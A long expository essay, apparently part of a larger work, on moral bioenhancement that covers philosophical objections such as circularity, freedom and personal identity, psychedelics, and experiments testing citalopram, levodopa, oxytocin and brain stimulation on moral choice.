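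This second objection is more serious, as some invented figures show. If one person in ten million would release a deadly virus, a world of eight billion people contains 800 of them, and a treatment that cured half would leave 400. Climate change is different because action on it depends on what large numbers of people will support. A treatment that raised support for a costly treaty from 45 to 55 per cent of voters might get it passed, even if it had no effect on many of them. So Persson and Savulescu's case is stronger for climate change than for terrorism, though they emphasised terrorism more when arguing that everyone must take part.

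Delay would also do harm. Harris observed that people would go on dying of diseases that faster research might have cured. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, noted that the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu feared could also make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that the proposal threatens the development of the moral enhancement it recommends.

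### Who decides what counts as better

Andersson (2014) stated the circularity problem in the title of a blog post, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. If people are morally deficient, the people in charge of the remedy are deficient too.

1. People need the treatment because some of their moral capacities are deficient.
2. Those who design, choose and approve it must use the same capacities to decide what would be an improvement.
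3. Their decision is therefore open to the errors that the treatment is meant to correct.
4. Afterwards, patients judge the result with the capacities the treatment has given them, so they may approve of it whether or not it has improved them.
5. Neither approval beforehand nor approval afterwards shows that the treatment is an improvement.

Step 2 is false in some cases. James uses his beliefs about fairness to criticise his emotional reactions, so he does not depend on the part of himself that has gone wrong. A woman may be convinced that she should give more to the poor, and want a drug because she cannot summon the sympathy to do it. Many of the people Persson and Savulescu describe may be like her, in that they know climate change is serious but do not care enough to act.

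The problem arises again when a person's moral beliefs are mistaken. Douglas mentions Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required exterminating the Jews and therefore suppressing any sympathy for them. Himmler would have regarded a drug that numbed this sympathy as a moral enhancement. Like James, he would have reasoned that an emotion was interfering with what he took to be his duty and looked for a way to weaken it.

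Step 4 is harder to reject. Suppose that 95 per cent of patients approve of a treatment when it has made them better, and 95 per cent also approve when it has made them worse. A doctor then can't use a patient's approval to tell whether the treatment helped. The hospital manager's approval would probably be just as uninformative, because she would judge her new decisions by the weight she gave to harm after using the headset.

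### Improving the method

Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, proposed to improve how people reach moral judgements without deciding in advance which judgements are right. If examiners graded people by their answers, somebody would have to establish that the examiners' own answers were reliable, and then that this second judgement was reliable, and so on. Schaefer and Savulescu started from a 1951 paper by the American philosopher John Rawls, who had described competent moral judges by their characteristics and not by their opinions. Their own list has six items:

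- logical competence
- conceptual understanding
- empirical competence, which includes knowing and assessing non-moral facts
- openness to changing one's mind
- empathetic understanding
- avoidance of bias

They chose empathy, an appreciation of what others are experiencing, over sympathy, because sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering and so already involves a moral position. But this neutrality limits what their method can correct. A manager with all six abilities could know how many patients would fare worse, imagine what they would go through, reason without error, and still give harm a weight of 2. The method would correct that weight if it came from ignorance or confusion, but not if she simply cared too little, because correcting that would require a position on how much she ought to care.

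Bias raises a similar difficulty. Schaefer and Savulescu define it as taking account of morally irrelevant factors, so somebody has to decide which factors are irrelevant. They also offer a more neutral definition, on which a person is biased only if she breaks her own standards, but they admit that a thoroughgoing racist would then not count as biased. They think such people are fairly rare today and that most racists are breaking standards they accept. If so, the neutral definition still covers people like James.

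The hardest case for Schaefer and Savulescu is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery but is too fond of him to do it. A more consistent Huck might have handed Jim over. They reply, plausibly, that better knowledge and more empathy would also have weakened Huck's belief in slavery. They add that when two views contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so becoming consistent gets rid of a combination that was certainly mistaken.

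This second reply proves less than it seems to. Suppose exactly one of Huck's two views is right, and he picks one at random and changes the other to match. He is then equally likely to be right about both or wrong about both, so on average he still has one right view out of two. Becoming consistent has not made him more reliable, and in the novel he was already doing the right thing.

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, in *Moral neuroenhancement*, also doubt that just increasing a feeling would make someone a better person. Counsellors who feel too much empathy can become exhausted, and people may give more to one named victim than to many anonymous ones. Earp and his co-authors would prefer to strengthen the ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate and to feel or suppress it accordingly. This describes good judgement better, but James and Himmler would have disagreed about when empathy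 is appropriate.

### Asking other people

The manager's approval is suspect because the headset may have produced it, so one could ask people who have never worn it. Suppose that half of all proposed treatments make people better and half make them worse, and that outsiders approve 80 per cent of the first kind and 30 per cent of the second. One outsider's approval then raises the chance that a treatment makes people better from 50 to about 73 per cent. A second outsider's approval raises it to about 88 per cent if she judges independently, but leaves it at about 73 per cent if she merely shares the first one's prejudices.

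Outsiders have often shared prejudices. Douglas recounts that in 1969 the Yale physiologist José Delgado hoped brain stimulation would help make people happier and less cruel. Within months other scientists were defending it as a way to quell civil rights riots, and researchers later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality. Those scientists had not undergone brain stimulation themselves, but this did not make them good judges. Protesters and gay people could have told them what they were getting wrong. This history also gives some support to Robert Sparrow, who argues in *Better living through chemistry* that people are much more likely to use any technology that shapes behaviour and dispositions for ill than for good.

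Neuroscientists cannot be neutral judges either. Rueda (2021), in *Socrates in the fMRI Scanner*, argues that findings about the brain support conclusions about what people should do only when combined with a moral premise. A scan might show that the manager now responds less to pictures of suffering, but not whether she responded too much before. Outside judges are most useful when they include the people the treatment affects, such as her patients, and have the power to stop it.

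### Small and reversible changes

Small, reversible changes limit the damage when judges make mistakes, but a series of them can still alter what a judge will accept. The manager who accepted five small headsets in turn became willing to accept the large one she had once refused. Being able to remove the small headsets would have helped her only if she had taken each one off and waited for her weight on harm to return to 3 before deciding again. She would then have valued the large headset at −2, as before, and refused it. A trial could require such breaks, but they would be useless for a treatment with permanent effects. Philosophers also dispute whether the standpoint she returns to should settle the question.

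A small change can also upset the balance between the things that contribute to moral judgement. The philosopher Nicholas Agar warned in 2015 that biomedical treatments would probably strengthen some of these and leave others as they were, which could make repugnant acts easier. Most people can see, for example, that a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs, but the idea horrifies them. If a drug made a surgeon care more about the number of lives saved but did not increase her horror of killing, she might kill the visitor.

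Some utilitarians might think the horror was always a mistake. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, finds that people disagree about how to improve moral psychology partly because they disagree about how it works. A cautious designer could still avoid weakening any reaction that keeps people from killing until the argument has advanced much further.

### Freedom to fall

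Harris's best-known objection draws on *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". People often know what is good and fail to do it, and Harris argues that being able to fail in this way is part of their freedom. In his view, there is no virtue in doing what one must, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also rule out virtue.

He also thought that such treatments would bypass reasoning. In his view, racial aversion probably rests on false beliefs and is unlikely to be a gut reaction like a fear of spiders, so education is the obvious remedy. He doubted that a drug could weaken someone's aversion to other races without also weakening the aversion she ought to feel towards a torturer.

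Douglas replied that therapists can reduce a fear of spiders by gradual exposure, even if the patient still believes that harmless spiders are poisonous. He also cited psychological research suggesting that automatic racial bias is not correlated with racial stereotypes, so correcting the stereotypes might not remove the bias. As for freedom, James already believes that he should treat defendants equally, so the drug would remove an obstacle to doing what he thinks is right. Where a treatment did reduce someone's freedom to do wrong, Douglas thought the loss might be worth it, as when a bystander prevents a murder. He took the worry about precision more seriously, and accepted that a history of such attempts might show that they usually make people worse.

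Persson and Savulescu answered Harris several times, and in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* they presented a dilemma. If people can be free even when causes fully determine their choices, they remain free when a treatment causes them to do more often what they think is good. If people are free only when causes do not fully determine their choices, no treatment can be fully effective, because their freedom limits it. This is a good defence of treatments that help people live up to their own standards, but it does not cover treatments that change what people think is good, and those are the ones that create the circularity problem.

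Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argued that Harris had also misunderstood what it means to enhance sympathy. They wanted people to feel more sympathy when they have reasons to feel it, so a drug that clouded a person's awareness of suffering could not count as an enhancement. They also borrowed an example from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mechanism in your brain would change your mind if you were about to make a wrong decision. You make the right decision for your own reasons, so the mechanism never operates. You could not have decided wrongly, but you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else.

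They had earlier expanded this idea into the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape, but ignores minor wrongs such as petty theft. Persson and Savulescu do not count Frankfurt's mechanism or the machine as moral enhancement, because neither improves anyone's motives. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the similar point that a person may keep all his immoral motives when a device prevents him from acting on them.

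Harris asked who would review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggested an elected assembly, but the machine would change its members' minds too if they were about to permit the killing or torture of innocent people. Few people would object to that ban, but the arrangement is worrying because it would protect a mistaken ban equally well. If Dutch designers in 1950 had included abortion among the permanent bans, no later assembly could have removed it, and its members would not have noticed anything stopping them.

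Harris thought the value of freedom lay in being able to do wrong. Being able to reconsider what is wrong seems more important, and James's drug would leave him that ability. Treatments that act on the brain may even be safer in this respect than some technologies outside it. Danaher argues in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement* that such treatments are less likely to bypass conscious moral reasoning than apps and algorithms, some of which perform moral tasks for a person, such as sending affectionate messages automatically.

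### Whether the patient survives

Parker Crutchfield's more startling objection, in *Moral Enhancement Can Kill*, starts from five studies in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people which mental changes would most alter who someone is. Participants considered brain transplants, a pill that changes the mind, souls moving to new bodies, reincarnation, and meeting an old friend after many years. In every study, participants treated moral traits as more important to identity than any other mental feature, including memory.

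Crutchfield imagines a drug that replaces all of a woman's hundred moral traits at once. If moral traits are essential to identity, the woman who took the drug no longer exists, and so is not alive. A different person leaves the clinic with her body and most of her memories, and may believe she is the same woman.

The conclusion follows only if ordinary opinion about identity is correct. Crutchfield assumes this for most of his argument, but surveys cannot establish it. His example is extreme, whereas the headset lowers one of the manager's weights by a third, and hardly anyone would think the manager had died. Crutchfield accepts that gradual change may leave a person's identity intact, and that a volunteer may survive even a drastic change because her wish to be a better person lasts throughout.

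Douglas had answered a milder version of the worry in 2008. People change greatly after a traumatic experience, and nobody concludes that they have literally become someone else. If a treatment would alter traits central to a person's character, he argued, she has a reason to keep them only if they have some value. This argument is persuasive for James's racial aversion. But many people seem to want to keep their moral traits as they are. In a survey of nineteen traits that Douglas cites, respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

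In a case as extreme as Crutchfield's, the woman who said she was glad to have taken the drug would be a different person from the one who took it, so her approval would count for even less than the circularity problem suggests.

### Psychedelics

Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, which is found in magic mushrooms, are a real case to compare with these imaginary ones. Some patients who took psychedelics for depression said they had reconnected with values that had faded over the years. If they are right, the drug helped them live by standards they already had. But they may instead have picked up new values, from the drug or from their therapists, and mistaken them for their own. Langlitz, Dyck and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry* that researchers need to find out which happens.

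The history of psychedelics suggests that they don't push people in one political direction. Members of the American counterculture used them to free themselves from their society, while young Huichol people in Mexico ate peyote, a cactus containing mescaline, to become full members of theirs. Some Amazonian societies took psychedelics in rituals to prepare for violent conflict with other groups. More recently, reports have linked the drugs to the radicalisation of some far-right groups in the United States. One study did find that people who had had intense psychedelic experiences were more likely to hold liberal views and less likely to hold authoritarian ones, but this may be because liberals are keener to take the drugs.

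Psychedelics, then, seem to strengthen values that are already present, but these could be the user's own or those of the people around her. Langlitz and colleagues report that the drugs make people more suggestible while giving them a sense of direct insight that needs no outside evidence. A patient could therefore adopt her therapist's outlook and feel she had rediscovered her own values. The circularity problem is that a treatment may lead patients to approve of it whatever it has done to them. Psychedelics may also make those patients feel certain that they are right.

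Earp and his co-authors say that using a drug for moral enhancement is most likely to be permissible if the drug assists ordinary moral learning and leaves room for conscious reflection and criticism, and if people take it only after thorough research and with valid consent. They discuss psychedelics as a subject for research but do not claim that any existing drug meets all three conditions. Suggestibility threatens conscious reflection and criticism, at least until the drug's effects wear off and perhaps for longer if the sense of insight remains.

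Consent is also difficult, because patients have to use their present values to decide whether to risk changing them. The psychiatrist William Smith and the medical ethicist Dominic Sisti have called for doctors to warn patients that their ethical outlook may shift in ways they cannot fully foresee. Such a warning is honest and lets people who are content with their outlook refuse, but it does not remove the difficulty for those who accept.

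Philosophers' interest in the subject has grown. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, January 2025) is a plan for a review of the arguments for and against taking psychedelics voluntarily to become a better person. The reviewers intend to check, among other things, whether writers cite scientific evidence selectively or dwell on the benefits more than the harms. The plan reports no findings. The review will exclude mainly empirical papers, so even when finished it would not settle whether the drugs restore old values or instil new ones.

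A proposal from the 1950s could help to answer that. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace noticed that white Americans who took mescaline in a laboratory described very different effects from Native Americans who ate peyote in religious ceremonies. He suggested testing the same drug at the same dose in different cultural settings. Langlitz and colleagues would like researchers to revive the idea.

Researchers could adapt it by asking 200 volunteers to list the values they feel they have neglected. Half would then take the drug with guides who talk about family, and half with guides who talk about nature. Suppose a fifth of each group had listed nature. If 60 per cent of those with the nature guides later said they had reconnected with nature, against 20 per cent of the others, the guides had probably supplied much of what people thought they had rediscovered. Giving a placebo to further groups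 with the same guides would show how much of the effect came from the conversation alone. They should also question the volunteers' old friends, since people are poor at listing their own norms and may really have forgotten a value they once held.

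## What drugs and brain stimulation have done to moral choice, 2010 to 2026

Most of what researchers know about psychedelics and values comes from users' own reports. Experimenters have tested antidepressants, hormones and electrical brain stimulation more directly, by giving volunteers moral stories to judge, or choices that involve money and pain, and comparing the results with those of a dummy treatment. These experiments bear on premise 2 of the argument about changing standpoints, that using some technologies changes the user's standpoint.

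### Magnets and other people's intentions

People usually consider intentions when they judge an action, so they blame someone who poisons a friend's coffee even if the friend never drinks it. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear, is active when people think about what others believe and intend. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested whether people need this region for moral judgement. They used magnetic stimulation, which applies a magnetic field to the scalp to create weak currents that briefly disrupt firing in nearby brain cells.

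Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* describes two experiments by the team, one with eight volunteers and one with twelve. The eight had 25 minutes of stimulation and then rated the actions of characters in stories from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). The twelve had a half-second burst as they made each judgement. In one story, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge that he knows is unsafe, and she gets across unharmed. Volunteers rated failed attempts like this as more permissible than they did when the team stimulated a control site. Young also told Live Science that volunteers judged accidents more harshly.

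Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, said that stimulation biased people's judgements without completely reversing them (Medical Xpress, *Moral judgments can be altered by disrupting specific brain region*, 2010). Even so, this comes closer to a change in a moral capacity than anything in the history of the contraceptive pill. The volunteers had read that the man knew about the bridge, but they made less use of that information. The effect was temporary, and twenty people is a very small sample for a claim about moral judgement in general.

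Later researchers mostly used direct current stimulation, which passes a weak constant current between electrodes on the head. Their results are not very consistent. Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, noted that stimulating the right temporo-parietal junction sometimes changed mainly how people judged attempted harm and sometimes mainly how they judged accidents. The effect also seems to depend on the strength of the current. In one experiment, 1.5 milliamps made people judge accidental harm more severely, while 0.8 milliamps made them judge it more leniently.

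Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) review that experiment, among others, in *Breakdown of intention-based outcome evaluation after transient right temporoparietal junction deactivation*, and report their own with 62 students. The students watched one player divide money with another. A computer sometimes swapped the shares, so a generous player could end up giving little. After 20 minutes of a current meant to dampen the region, students rated generous players lower than before. On a seven-point scale, the average fell from 4.59 to 4.03 when the other player did well and from 4.43 to 3.95 when the other player did badly. Ratings of selfish players hardly changed. If dampening the region simply made people neglect intentions, they should have judged selfish players more favourably, as they did the man at the bridge in 2010. Stimulating this region can probably affect how people use intentions,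 but this evidence is not enough to predict which judgements a device would change, or in which direction.

### Citalopram and imagined harm

The other early experiment used citalopram, a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single high dose and asked them about imaginary dilemmas. *Serotonin regulates our moral judgements* (Bownds, 2010) describes two of them. In one, a person can save five people by pushing somebody in front of a train. In the other, the person can save them by flipping a switch that sends the train towards one person instead. Volunteers on citalopram became less willing to endorse hands-on harm, such as pushing somebody.

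People on the drug also became less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. Rejecting an offer costs the other player money, but it also enforces a norm of fairness. The same reluctance to harm others that protects the man beside the track may therefore also keep people from punishing a greedy player. The drug had stronger effects on people who scored high on empathy.

People disagree about whether more reluctance to harm would be an improvement. *Normal Human Variation* points out that the early evidence came only from hypothetical dilemmas about innocent victims. Because people do not always act as they say they would, Crockett's team designed an experiment in which choices had consequences.

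### The price of a shock

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues tested two drugs on healthy people aged 18 to 35. In one study, 43 volunteers took citalopram and 46 took a placebo. In the other, 43 took levodopa, which raises dopamine in the brain, and 43 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

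The team first gave each volunteer a series of electric shocks on the wrist to find a level that was mildly painful but bearable. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The volunteer always received the money, but the shocks went to the volunteer in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the team carried it out.

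To describe the choices, Crockett and colleagues used this equation:

Δ*V* = (1 − κ) × *L*ₘ × Δ*m* − κ × *L*ₛ × Δ*s*

- Δ*V* is how much better or worse the volunteer finds the alternative than the option already highlighted on the screen. If it is positive, she will tend to switch.
- Δ*m* is the difference in money between the two options, and Δ*s* is the difference in the number of shocks.
- κ, the Greek letter kappa, is harm aversion, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a little more money, and a person with a κ close to 1 would give up a great deal to prevent a single shock. Each volunteer has one κ for her own pain and another for the stranger's.
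- *L*ₘ and *L*ₛ allow for the fact that people tend to mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Each equals 1 when the change is for the better, and a number called λ when it is for the worse, which means less money or more shocks.

Neither drug had a significant effect on λ, so we can set it to 1 for illustration. A volunteer then breaks even when the money she gains for each extra shock equals κ ÷ (1 − κ), which is the price of a shock. With money in pounds, a κ of 0.31 gives a price of about 45p, and a κ of 0.42 gives about 72p. These are close to the average prices the team estimated for shocks to a stranger.

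| Who gets the shock | Price on placebo | Price on citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

Suppose somebody offers 60p for one extra shock to the stranger. For a person with a κ of 0.31, the offer is worth 0.69 × 0.60 − 0.31, or about +0.10, and she accepts. For a person with a κ of 0.42, the same offer is worth 0.58 × 0.60 − 0.42, or about −0.07, and she refuses.

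People are not perfectly consistent, so the full model turns Δ*V* into a probability. A parameter, γ, sets how closely a person's choices follow Δ*V*. If γ were 10, the typical person on placebo would accept the 60p about three times in four, and the typical person on citalopram about one time in three. The model correctly predicted 84 per cent of choices in the citalopram study.

Each volunteer took either citalopram or placebo, so the 60p example compares two typical people, one from each group. The team assigned volunteers at random, so the drug probably caused the difference between the groups. Over the whole session, volunteers on citalopram gave strangers an average of 35 fewer shocks than volunteers on placebo, and gave themselves 30 fewer.

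The price of a shock plays the same role as the weight *w* in the hospital manager's calculation. Her headset lowers the weight on harm from 3 to 2, whereas citalopram raised the price of a shock to a stranger by about two thirds. This is good evidence that a technology can shift such a weight far enough to make people refuse some options they would otherwise accept, at least for a few hours.

It is less clear that citalopram changed anything specifically moral. It raised the price volunteers put on their own pain about as much as the price they put on a stranger's, and had no detectable effect on how much they favoured the stranger over themselves. This fits a hypothesis in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. Someone who became more averse to pain in general would spare strangers more often without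 becoming less selfish.

The team ruled out some more mundane explanations. Volunteers on citalopram felt pain at the same level as the others. Slower key presses alone could not explain the result, because in half the choices pressing the key reduced the shocks. Some volunteers on the drug felt more troubled and feeble, but its effect remained after the team allowed for mood. Lighter people, who got a larger dose for their weight, also showed a larger effect.

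### Levodopa and the stranger's pain

Most people on placebo were "hyperaltruistic", meaning they wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. The difference was about 10p per shock. It was not significant in the levodopa group, which gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session than the placebo group did.

This result is weaker than the one for citalopram. Levodopa had no significant effect on either κ alone, only on the gap between them, where the *p*-value was 0.04. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally call values below 0.05 significant. A direct test of whether the two drugs differed in their effect on the gap gave a *p*-value of 0.15. The experiment therefore supports the claim that levodopa reduces hyperaltruism, but it does not establish that citalopram has no effect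 on it.

Crockett and colleagues also suggested that people may spare strangers out of caution, because they know how much a shock hurts themselves but can only guess how much it hurts someone else. People did take longer over choices about the stranger, and levodopa shortened this delay, possibly because dopamine made them less uncertain about the stranger's pain.

If that is right, levodopa changed people's estimate of the harm but may not have changed how much they cared about it. It is hard to tell which has happened from choices alone, just as the manager's verdict could flip because she cared less or because she learnt that the harm was smaller. An experimenter would also have to ask people how much they thought the shocks hurt the stranger.

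### Oxytocin and the description of a choice

For *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Chinese researchers did ask people how they saw the task. They began with 80 students who took no drug and who made choices about money and electric shocks, with the shocks going either to themselves or to a stranger. Some choices offered gains, such as ¥15 with ten shocks or ¥10 with five. Others imposed losses, such as ¥10 with ten shocks or ¥15 with five. In both versions, five extra shocks left the student ¥5 better off. Students were hyperaltruistic, sparing the stranger more than themselves, when they stood to gain but not when they stood to lose. Rewording the choices as losses had therefore removed hyperaltruism, as levodopa had in London.

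In a second experiment, 46 men, out of a planned 60, sniffed oxytocin on one laboratory visit and salt water on the other. On oxytocin, the men again spared the stranger more than themselves, even when they stood to lose money. They were also more likely than on salt water to describe those choices as harming someone for their own benefit. Oxytocin may thus have worked partly by changing the men's moral perception of what they were doing.

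On oxytocin, the men chose the more painful option more often overall, although the word "restores" in the title suggests a recovery of kindness. Hyperaltruism is the gap between how often a man spares a stranger and how often he spares himself, so it can grow while strangers suffer more. For example, a man who spares the stranger in five choices out of ten, and himself in five, is not hyperaltruistic. If oxytocin led him to spare the stranger in four and himself in two, he would become hyperaltruistic, but the stranger would get an extra shock.

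Other research on hormones gives little reason for confidence. *Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022) reviewed twenty studies and gave the randomised trials an average quality score of 38 per cent. One of the studies found that stressed people with more cortisol made fewer altruistic decisions in highly emotional dilemmas, while another found that such people made more of them in everyday dilemmas. In a trial with 48 men, oxytocin made no significant difference to how often they accepted harming one person to help others.

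### Electrical currents and generosity

Hu and colleagues had a more precise theory than most. They had earlier found that fast brain rhythms, known as gamma, were more closely matched between a frontal and a parietal region in generous people. They therefore sent matching currents to both regions to see whether people would become more generous. During stimulation, volunteers put slightly more weight on a stranger's money.

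Each of the 44 students in the final analysis made 540 choices, some under gamma stimulation, some under slower "alpha" stimulation, and some under a sham that ran for only two seconds at a time. The team could use about 312 of each student's choices, because in the rest the student gave up nothing by choosing the option that was better for the other person. Students chose the altruistic option with a probability of 0.16 under gamma, 0.14 under alpha and 0.15 under sham. With roughly a hundred usable choices per condition, the average student made about one more altruistic choice under gamma than under sham.

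The tests behind these figures were one-sided, so the team counted only an increase in altruism as evidence. The *p*-values were 0.032 against alpha and 0.028 against sham. Two-sided tests would roughly double both, to just above 0.05, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero. A one-sided test is defensible because the team had predicted an increase, but it makes the evidence look stronger than the two-sided test many readers would assume. The analysis of the weights behind the choices gave a clearer result, with a *p*-value of 0.013 for the overall effect of stimulation.

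Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record brain activity during stimulation, so they cannot confirm that the currents synchronized the two regions. The effect seemed larger when the student had less money than the other person, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, it is small, since people receiving the stimulation still chose the selfish option more than four times in five.

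### Twenty-five experiments on aggression

Researchers have also hoped that brain stimulation would make people less aggressive. *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 experiments that applied direct current, mostly to the front of the brain, and measured anger or aggression. In some of them, volunteers played laboratory games in which they could retaliate against someone who had provoked them.

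The average effect, measured as Hedges' *g* (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals), was −0.03. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The confidence interval ran from −0.30, a modest reduction in anger and aggression, to +0.24, a modest increase. Results varied enormously between experiments. Removing one extreme experiment, in which stimulation seemed to make people much more aggressive, moved the average to −0.11, which was still not statistically significant.

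Such stimulation may still have a small effect, or one limited to certain people or electrode placements, that the experiments missed. Their average statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists, was 0.33, while researchers normally aim for 0.80. Taken together, the 25 experiments had enough power to detect a medium effect, so a medium effect on average is unlikely.

Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 kinds of stimulation, of which 10 work. With a power of 0.33, they would detect about three of the 10. By chance, they would also get a significant result for about 5 per cent of the 90 that do nothing, which is four or five. More than half of the successes they report would then be false. Nobody knows what proportion of treatments work, but the example is a reason to be careful with surprising results from eight or twelve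 people.

Denson and colleagues' null result does not refute Hu and colleagues, because they used a different kind of current from the one in Zurich and studied anger rather than generosity. But it is evidence against assuming that stimulating a brain region involved in self-control will make people behave better. Citalopram remains the best-supported case because the experiment had more participants, a large effect and a plausible mechanism.

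### Weights, abilities and time

In most of these experiments, the treatment changed how much weight people gave something in a choice, which is different from changing how well they judge. There is no established correct answer to whether a shock to a stranger is worth 44p or 73p, so the price alone cannot show whether citalopram improved or damaged anyone's moral ability.

Some abilities that people use in moral judgement can be scored as right or wrong. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review from 2017, lists an experiment in which a current over the right temporoparietal junction made people 6.8 per cent better at detecting when others were lying. The answers can be scored if the experimenter knows who lied. The 2010 experiments with magnets could have included a similar test, because the stories stated what each character knew. If the team had also asked volunteers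 what the man believed about the bridge, it could have distinguished people who had lost track of his belief from those who remembered it and no longer cared.

The experiments also tested people while the treatment was active. Crockett's volunteers began making their choices three hours after taking citalopram or one hour after levodopa, so that each drug would be at its peak. The men in the oxytocin study began 35 minutes after using the spray. In Zurich, each block of real stimulation lasted about two minutes, and the team put sham blocks between them so that no lasting effect would distort the comparison. This timing is sensible for detecting temporary changes, but it cannot show whether any change is permanent.

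The experiment does not show that the millions of people who take citalopram every day for months or years value strangers' pain more highly as a result. Crockett and colleagues warn that the drugs probably affect patients differently from healthy volunteers. To find out, researchers would have to test patients during treatment and again after they stopped. If the price of a shock went back to 44p, the drug would have changed a weight only while the patient was taking it, but if the price stayed at 73p, the patient's standpoint would have changed more lastingly.

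These experiments also do not show how treated people judge the treatment, which is what the manager's case is about. Crockett's volunteers could not tell whether they had taken a drug or a placebo, so they could not assess the drug from experience. The men in China guessed which spray they had received, and the students in Zurich rated how uncomfortable the stimulation was. When a volunteer on citalopram refuses 60p, her refusal shows how she judges the offer, but not whether she would want to take citalopram before making such decisions. She might answer that question differently on the drug and off it, and researchers could easily ask her at both times.

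### Deep brain stimulation

People with brain implants live with stimulation for years, and some researchers have asked them about it. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep inside the brain and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin. Doctors use it mainly to treat Parkinson's disease, and it can greatly reduce tremor and stiffness.

In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and his colleagues in Paris reported on interviews with 29 Parkinson's patients before surgery to implant a brain stimulator and again about 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better, but many had trouble in their marriages or at work, and some said they no longer felt like themselves. Such reports led philosophers to ask whether the stimulator could turn a patient into a different person.

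Frédéric Gilbert and two colleagues argued in 2018 that the debate over whether deep brain stimulation changes personality had gone far beyond the evidence. They found that many articles on the subject were theoretical and repeatedly cited the same few cases. Parkinson's disease can itself change mood and behaviour. Doctors also usually reduce a patient's dopamine drugs after the electrodes are implanted, so a patient who becomes withdrawn may be reacting to the lower dose. A patient who can suddenly walk again may quarrel with a spouse who has become used to being the carer, even if the stimulation has not changed his character.

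These are good reasons to doubt that the device commonly changes personality, but they do not explain every case. When a patient's behaviour changes within minutes of an adjustment to the current and changes back when doctors reverse it, neither the disease nor the marriage is a likely cause. It is harder to tell whether moral capacity has changed, because it is different from personality. A patient can become more talkative or impatient and still notice harm as well as before. A patient's report that he doesn't feel like himself is important, but it does not show whether he now cares less about other people.

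Patients also differ in how they see the change. Sanneke de Haan and her colleagues in the Netherlands interviewed 18 people who had received implants for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Many described worrying less and trusting themselves more, and some felt they had become more themselves. The implant had already affected them when they gave these answers, so their approval is open to the same doubt as the manager's.

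In 2004, Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease. Brain stimulation let him move, but it also made him manic, and medication did not control the mania. Without stimulation he was clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors considered him unfit to decide about his treatment while the device was on, so they turned it off before asking him to choose. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulation on rather than in a nursing home with it off.

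The mania cannot easily explain his choice, because he was not manic when he made it. He also knew both conditions from experience, unlike the manager when the company first offers her the headset. But he may have chosen the hospital only because he wanted to be able to move, and put up with the mania for that reason. His decision shows that he preferred life with the device, but not what he thought of the judgements he made while it was on.

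## Whether the earlier or the later standpoint should count, 2006 to 2026

Doctors had a medical reason to let the Dutch patient with a brain stimulator decide only while he was clear-headed, because mania impairs judgement. Often, though, a person is of sound mind at both times. A woman may dread having a child and later adore him, and philosophers disagree about which of her opinions should settle whether to have the child.

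### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, thought rational choice theory suited only ordinary decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. A big decision, in her sense, changes a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. The person knows this when she makes it, and the option she turned down stays on her mind afterwards. Edward VIII's decision to give up the British throne for the woman he loved fits this description.

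Ullmann-Margalit uses the term "rationality base" for the beliefs, desires and commitments that a person draws on in deciding (Oxford University Press, 2021). The difficulty is that a person calculating whether a big decision is worth making has to use her present rationality base, which the decision will replace. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they became parents. Eventually he had a child, became as boring as they were, and was happy. He had predicted the facts correctly, and his earlier and later selves disagree only about whether the result is good, as the hospital manager's do about her headset.

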